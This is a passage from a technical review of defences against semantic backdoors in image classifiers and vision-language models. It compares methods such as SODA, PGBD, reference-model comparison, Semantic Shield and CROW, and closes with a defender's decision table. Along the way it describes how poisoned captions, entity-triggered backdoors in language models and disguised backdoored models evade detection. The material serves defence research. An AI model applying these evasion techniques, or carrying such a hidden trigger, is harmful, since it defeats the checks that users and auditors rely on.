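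Sunglasses are also the only clearly semantic trigger in the test. The sunglasses were real, but the tattoo and masks were added with Snapchat filters. The tattoo had only one design, so it resembles a patch, and nobody checked whether a real tattoo or mask would activate the backdoor. The paper doesn't report poisoned accuracy, so we don't know whether the repaired model recognises people wearing sunglasses.

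An earlier version of the paper, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on the settings. The team kept the best result from 50 rounds of training for each rival method, which favours the rivals. But they adjusted PGBD's settings for each of the three triggers, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. For sunglasses they raised the penalty λ from 10 to 25, and their own tests show that a stronger penalty reduces clean accuracy. The sunglasses collection averaged only 53 photographs per person, so a few test images could shift the percentages noticeably.

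The preprint also describes a variant that doesn't need to know the attacker's target class because it tries each class in turn. When the trigger was sunglasses, this variant cut attack success to 1.7% but also cut clean accuracy to 63.3%. Its figures for masks, 0.4% and 54.0%, are identical to those listed for a blended pattern on a different dataset, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. With another variant, which reconstructs the trigger first, mask attacks still succeeded 56.7% of the time.

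### SODA, an earlier repair method

*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024; not the team that built BDMAE) introduced SODA, a defence against semantic backdoors that finds the backdoor before removing it. A year later, Amula and colleagues wrongly called PGBD the "first-ever defense against semantic attacks", much the same claim the earlier paper had made for SODA. The PGBD experiments don't compare the two methods.

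SODA looks for neurons that have an unusual effect on one class. It takes clean images, raises the value of one neuron in the last hidden layer by 1, and records the average change in each class's score. Adding a fixed amount can reveal the effect of a neuron that responds to a rare feature. Such a neuron may be inactive on every clean image, in which case switching it off would have no effect.

Each class now has a list of numbers showing how strongly every neuron affects it. SODA computes the correlation between each list and the average of the others. An exceptionally low correlation points to the attacker's target class. In one example, a digit classifier labelled an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes.

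SODA next looks for the class whose clean images get an unusually high score for the attacker's class. In the example, that class was 8 and the attacker's class was 3. To remove the backdoor, SODA alters clean 8s step by step until the model labels them as 3s. It then fine-tunes the model on about 100 of these altered images, labelled correctly as 8s, together with 5% of the clean training data. The fine-tuning changes only the weights connected to the suspicious neurons.

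To test SODA, Sun and colleagues built 14 models with semantic backdoors and seven without. The triggers included green cars, road signs on a dark background, plaid shirts and kangaroos on grass. SODA identified the right pair of classes in all 14 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Repair reduced the attack success rate from an average of 97.2% to 0% in every model, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of two percentage points.

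Some of these zeros come from tests on very few photographs. The changes the paper lists for green cars are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set of seven images. No activations in seven trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 35%. The test for blue-background 8s apparently used 59 images, which lowers the limit to about 5%.

The other methods in the experiment did much worse. Pruning suspicious neurons removed the backdoor from six of the 14 models. Randomized smoothing comes closest to an input filter because it averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. It failed on all 14 models. In its best case, it lowered attack success by 21 percentage points and clean accuracy by 14 points.

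Neural Cleanse declared 13 of the 14 backdoored models clean and named the wrong class for the other. This is a problem for the standard version of PGBD, which relies on Neural Cleanse to find the attacker's class. For a suspected semantic trigger, the defender should therefore use the class SODA identifies or the PGBD variant that cycles through all classes.

Sun and colleagues also tried to evade SODA by training a model so that the neurons in its last hidden layer behaved more uniformly. SODA missed the backdoor only when this requirement was so strong that clean accuracy fell to 21% or less. SODA had more trouble with a different kind of semantic backdoor.

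### Comparing the model with reference models

Berta and colleagues, who study triggers from outside the model's task, imagine a consumer protection authority testing a company that trains models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, orders a model, supplies the data and training recipe, and then checks whether the company has added a backdoor.

The authority first trains reference models on its own computers, by default 14 clean ones and 14 with semantic backdoors. The clean models differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Each backdoored model has learned to put a randomly chosen, unrelated group of images into one of its classes. The authority uses the reference backdoors only to measure how far a backdoored model typically is from a clean one, so it doesn't need to guess the company's trigger.

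To measure that distance, the authority needs images on which a backdoor would affect the model's behavior. It recovers them from the model under test by inversion, which means searching for inputs that produce a desired result. For each class, it searches for ten images that the model confidently assigns to that class even though the model's internal features for them differ from those for a real example. In a model that had learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses, the search produced fruit-like pictures.

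Both models then process the same images. If z₁ and z₂ are the lists of class scores that they give to one image, the distance for that image is

d = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of d over all the images. A model's suspicion score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and the authority flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold to give the highest value of

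J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

on the reference models. Guessing gives a J of 0 and perfect separation gives 1. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, a J of 0.86 means that 26 of 28 verdicts were right.

The table compares the method with standard detectors. Where a detector had several versions, the table shows the best one. "Hardened" models went through adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model. The authority can ask for adversarial training as part of the order.

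| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, hardened | Imagenette | Imagenette, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model comparison on recovered images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Model comparison on ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | not tested | not tested |

SODA was right about only 15 of the 28 ordinary CIFAR-10 models, although it did better on models with stronger hardening, with a J of 0.64. The gap may arise because Sun and colleagues had tested it on rare varieties of objects the model was already trained to recognize, such as green cars. SODA also relies on one class standing out. When Berta and colleagues put a backdoor into all ten classes, SODA's J was at most 0.21, while model comparison separated the models perfectly.

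In this table, ordinary test images did at least as well as recovered ones, but recovered images worked better against a company that knows the method. Such a company can train a clean model first, then train the backdoored one to give nearly the same scores on clean images. Berta and colleagues mixed 15 of these disguised models with ten ordinary backdoored ones and 25 clean ones. Using recovered images and a larger reference pool, they reached a J of 0.72, or 43 correct verdicts out of 50, compared with a J of 0.48 using ordinary test images. Stronger disguises also made the backdoor harder for the attacker to activate.

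Faces were more difficult. On models that recognise 100 people, recovered images gave a J of 0.07, barely better than guessing, while the best alternative reached 0.71. Those models weren't hardened, which may partly explain the low score.

The method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse the threshold as long as its test order stays secret. A supplier who carelessly trains for too few rounds may look dishonest. A supplier who suspects a test can deliver a clean model and save the backdoor for real customers. The method is also of little use to an organisation that only wants one safe model, because anyone who can train 14 clean reference models can use one of them.

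### When the defender can only submit images

A defender without access to the weights or training data can test the model on one natural concept after another. These concepts should extend well beyond objects, since the triggers in the SODA experiments included backgrounds and lighting, and Berta and colleagues mention landmarks, vegetation and clothing styles. The defender also has to test the concepts in images of the model's own classes, because a backdoor triggered by green cars may not respond to green buses.

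A few photographs of each combination are enough for a first screening. With ten classes, 50 features and five photographs per combination, the tester needs 2,500 images. The tester looks for combinations in which at least three of the five photographs get the same wrong label. If a backdoor works on 80% of suitable photographs, this check catches it 94% of the time. The tester then runs the larger test, with hundreds of photographs, on any suspicious combination. The screening can't find a trigger that is missing from the list, and even five real photographs of a rare combination may be hard to get.

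None of the studies discussed here measured how often such a search finds an unknown semantic backdoor. In the closest work, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) hid 12 backdoors of three types in models and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover the triggers. This proved difficult for 16 tools that highlight the important parts of a given image. They point out that a tool tied to a particular dataset is poorly suited to finding faults that the dataset doesn't expose, and a list of concepts has the same weakness. Tools that generate revealing images avoid this problem, but they usually need access to the model's internals.

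The defender can compare the model's answers with those of an independently trained model and have a person review any disagreements. This doesn't require searching for the trigger. It can also expose a trigger that survives the filter, which comparing one model's answers before and after filtering cannot do. If the trigger is a green car, for example, a second model without the backdoor should still label the car correctly, so the two models' answers should differ.

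The amount of manual review depends on how often two models without backdoors disagree. If one is right on 95% of ordinary images and the other on 93%, they will disagree on between 2% and 12% of them. At 10,000 images a day, someone would have to review 200 to 1,200.

The two models must also be independent. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that plant a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder, which then passes it on to every model built on that encoder. Two suppliers who use the same encoder, or the same poisoned web images, could deliver models that make the same mistake. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) suggests checking for consistency across several encoders but doesn't test the idea. No study discussed here measured how well a second model catches semantic triggers.

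A third possibility is a filter that keeps only what the task needs. For road signs, a separate detector could find the sign, cut it out along its edge and replace everything else with grey. This would remove triggers such as a billboard, a striped wall or a dark background. A rectangular crop is weaker, because even the tightest square around a round sign is 21% background. Where colour doesn't matter, the filter can also convert the image to greyscale, which would disable a backdoor triggered by green cars.

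Such a filter can't remove a trigger in the part of the image it keeps, such as a sticker on the sign or sunglasses on a face. The model may also lose accuracy if it was trained on pictures with backgrounds, and the detector that finds the sign needs to be trustworthy too. The autoencoder that stopped the printed fours suggests that a narrow filter can work, but none of the studies discussed here tested a task-specific crop against a semantic backdoor.

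### Vision-language models

The best-documented defence for vision-language models works during training, so only someone who trains or fine-tunes the model can use it. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) is designed for models like CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and captions. A language model first lists visible features to expect from the caption, such as paws and fur for a dog. Training then teaches the image model to match regions of the image with these features and to pay little attention to regions that match none. It also gives less weight to pairs whose image matches the features poorly overall.

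On COCO photographs with a patch, an undefended model ranked the attacker's caption first 90.7% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the defended model. For two almost invisible triggers, the rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the test used 100 images, so the true rate could still be about 3%. The effect on ordinary use was mostly small. The largest loss was on Flickr30k, where the share of images with a correct caption in the model's top ten fell from 68.4% to 62.1%.

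Ishmam and Thomas also tested poisoned pairs in which unedited photographs of dogs had captions about boats. Without the defence, a boat caption appeared in the top ten for 82% of dog photographs in both collections. With the defence, the figure was 2.5%. This attack is close to a semantic trigger, but the mismatch is easy to detect because a dog has no boat parts, such as sails or a propeller.

The captioning attack by Shen and colleagues, whose concept triggers survived an autoencoder, offers no such clue. Its poisoned captions describe the dog correctly and add a fixed phrase, so the expected features would still match the picture. Semantic Shield would probably not reduce the weight of these pairs, but Ishmam and Thomas did not test it on such an attack. They expect it to work less well on charts and other images without clear visual features.

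Repair by fine-tuning has worked on semantic triggers in text-only language models. *CROW* (2024) trains a model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer. For a backdoor triggered by a particular entity in the user's instruction, this reduced the attack success rate from 89.1% to 3.5% without lowering the quality of the model's answers. The method is therefore worth trying on vision-language models, but this result is only weak evidence that it would work on triggers in images.

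A customer who uses a vision-language model through an online service can only test concepts and compare captions from independent models. Two correct captions can differ in wording, so the customer has to look for contradictions and unexplained additions. Searching for one repeated phrase would catch the backdoor that Shen and colleagues built, but it would miss an attack like the one in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, in which the attacker can vary the output.

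### Choosing a combination

A model may have a pixel-level backdoor instead of a semantic one, or both, so most models should still have an input filter if the service can tolerate the loss of accuracy. The defender should measure that loss after any repair, because the losses from filtering and repair can add up, and retrain any filter trained on the unrepaired model's outputs. If a second model checks the first, it should receive the unfiltered image so that errors caused by the filter also show up as disagreements.

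Inspecting the model once may not be enough, because Abbasi and colleagues describe models that seem harmless until a single bit of their weights changes in the computer's memory. After a repair, the defender should keep a checksum of the weights and regularly compare it with the checksum of the copy in use.

| Access | Suspected trigger | Measure to take | Place of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
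| Weights and some clean data | Rare variety of a known class, such as green cars | SODA, then a test on real photographs of the concept | After the repair, against pixel-level triggers |
| Weights and some clean data | Accessory, such as sunglasses | PGBD, cycling through all classes; check clean accuracy | After the repair, if accuracy allows |
| Training data, recipe and enough computing power | Any that the supplier may have added | Train a new model on the verified data | Optional |
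| Ability to order a test model from the supplier | Images from outside the task | Berta and colleagues' model comparison | In front of the model in use, since the test doesn't repair it |
| Queries only | Background or object beside the subject | Cut out the subject; test many concepts | The cut-out is the filter; a general one can follow it |
| Queries only | Part of the subject itself | Independent second model, with people reviewing disagreements | In front of the first model, against pixel-level triggers |
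| Queries and clean images from a narrow task | Images from outside the task | Autoencoder trained only on those images; reject inputs that it changes greatly | The main defence |
| Control over training a model like CLIP | Patches, faint patterns or captions that contradict the image | Semantic Shield | Optional addition when the model is in use |
| Queries to a vision-language model | Concept in the image, or a mismatch with the question | Concept tests and an independent second model | Against pixel-level triggers only |
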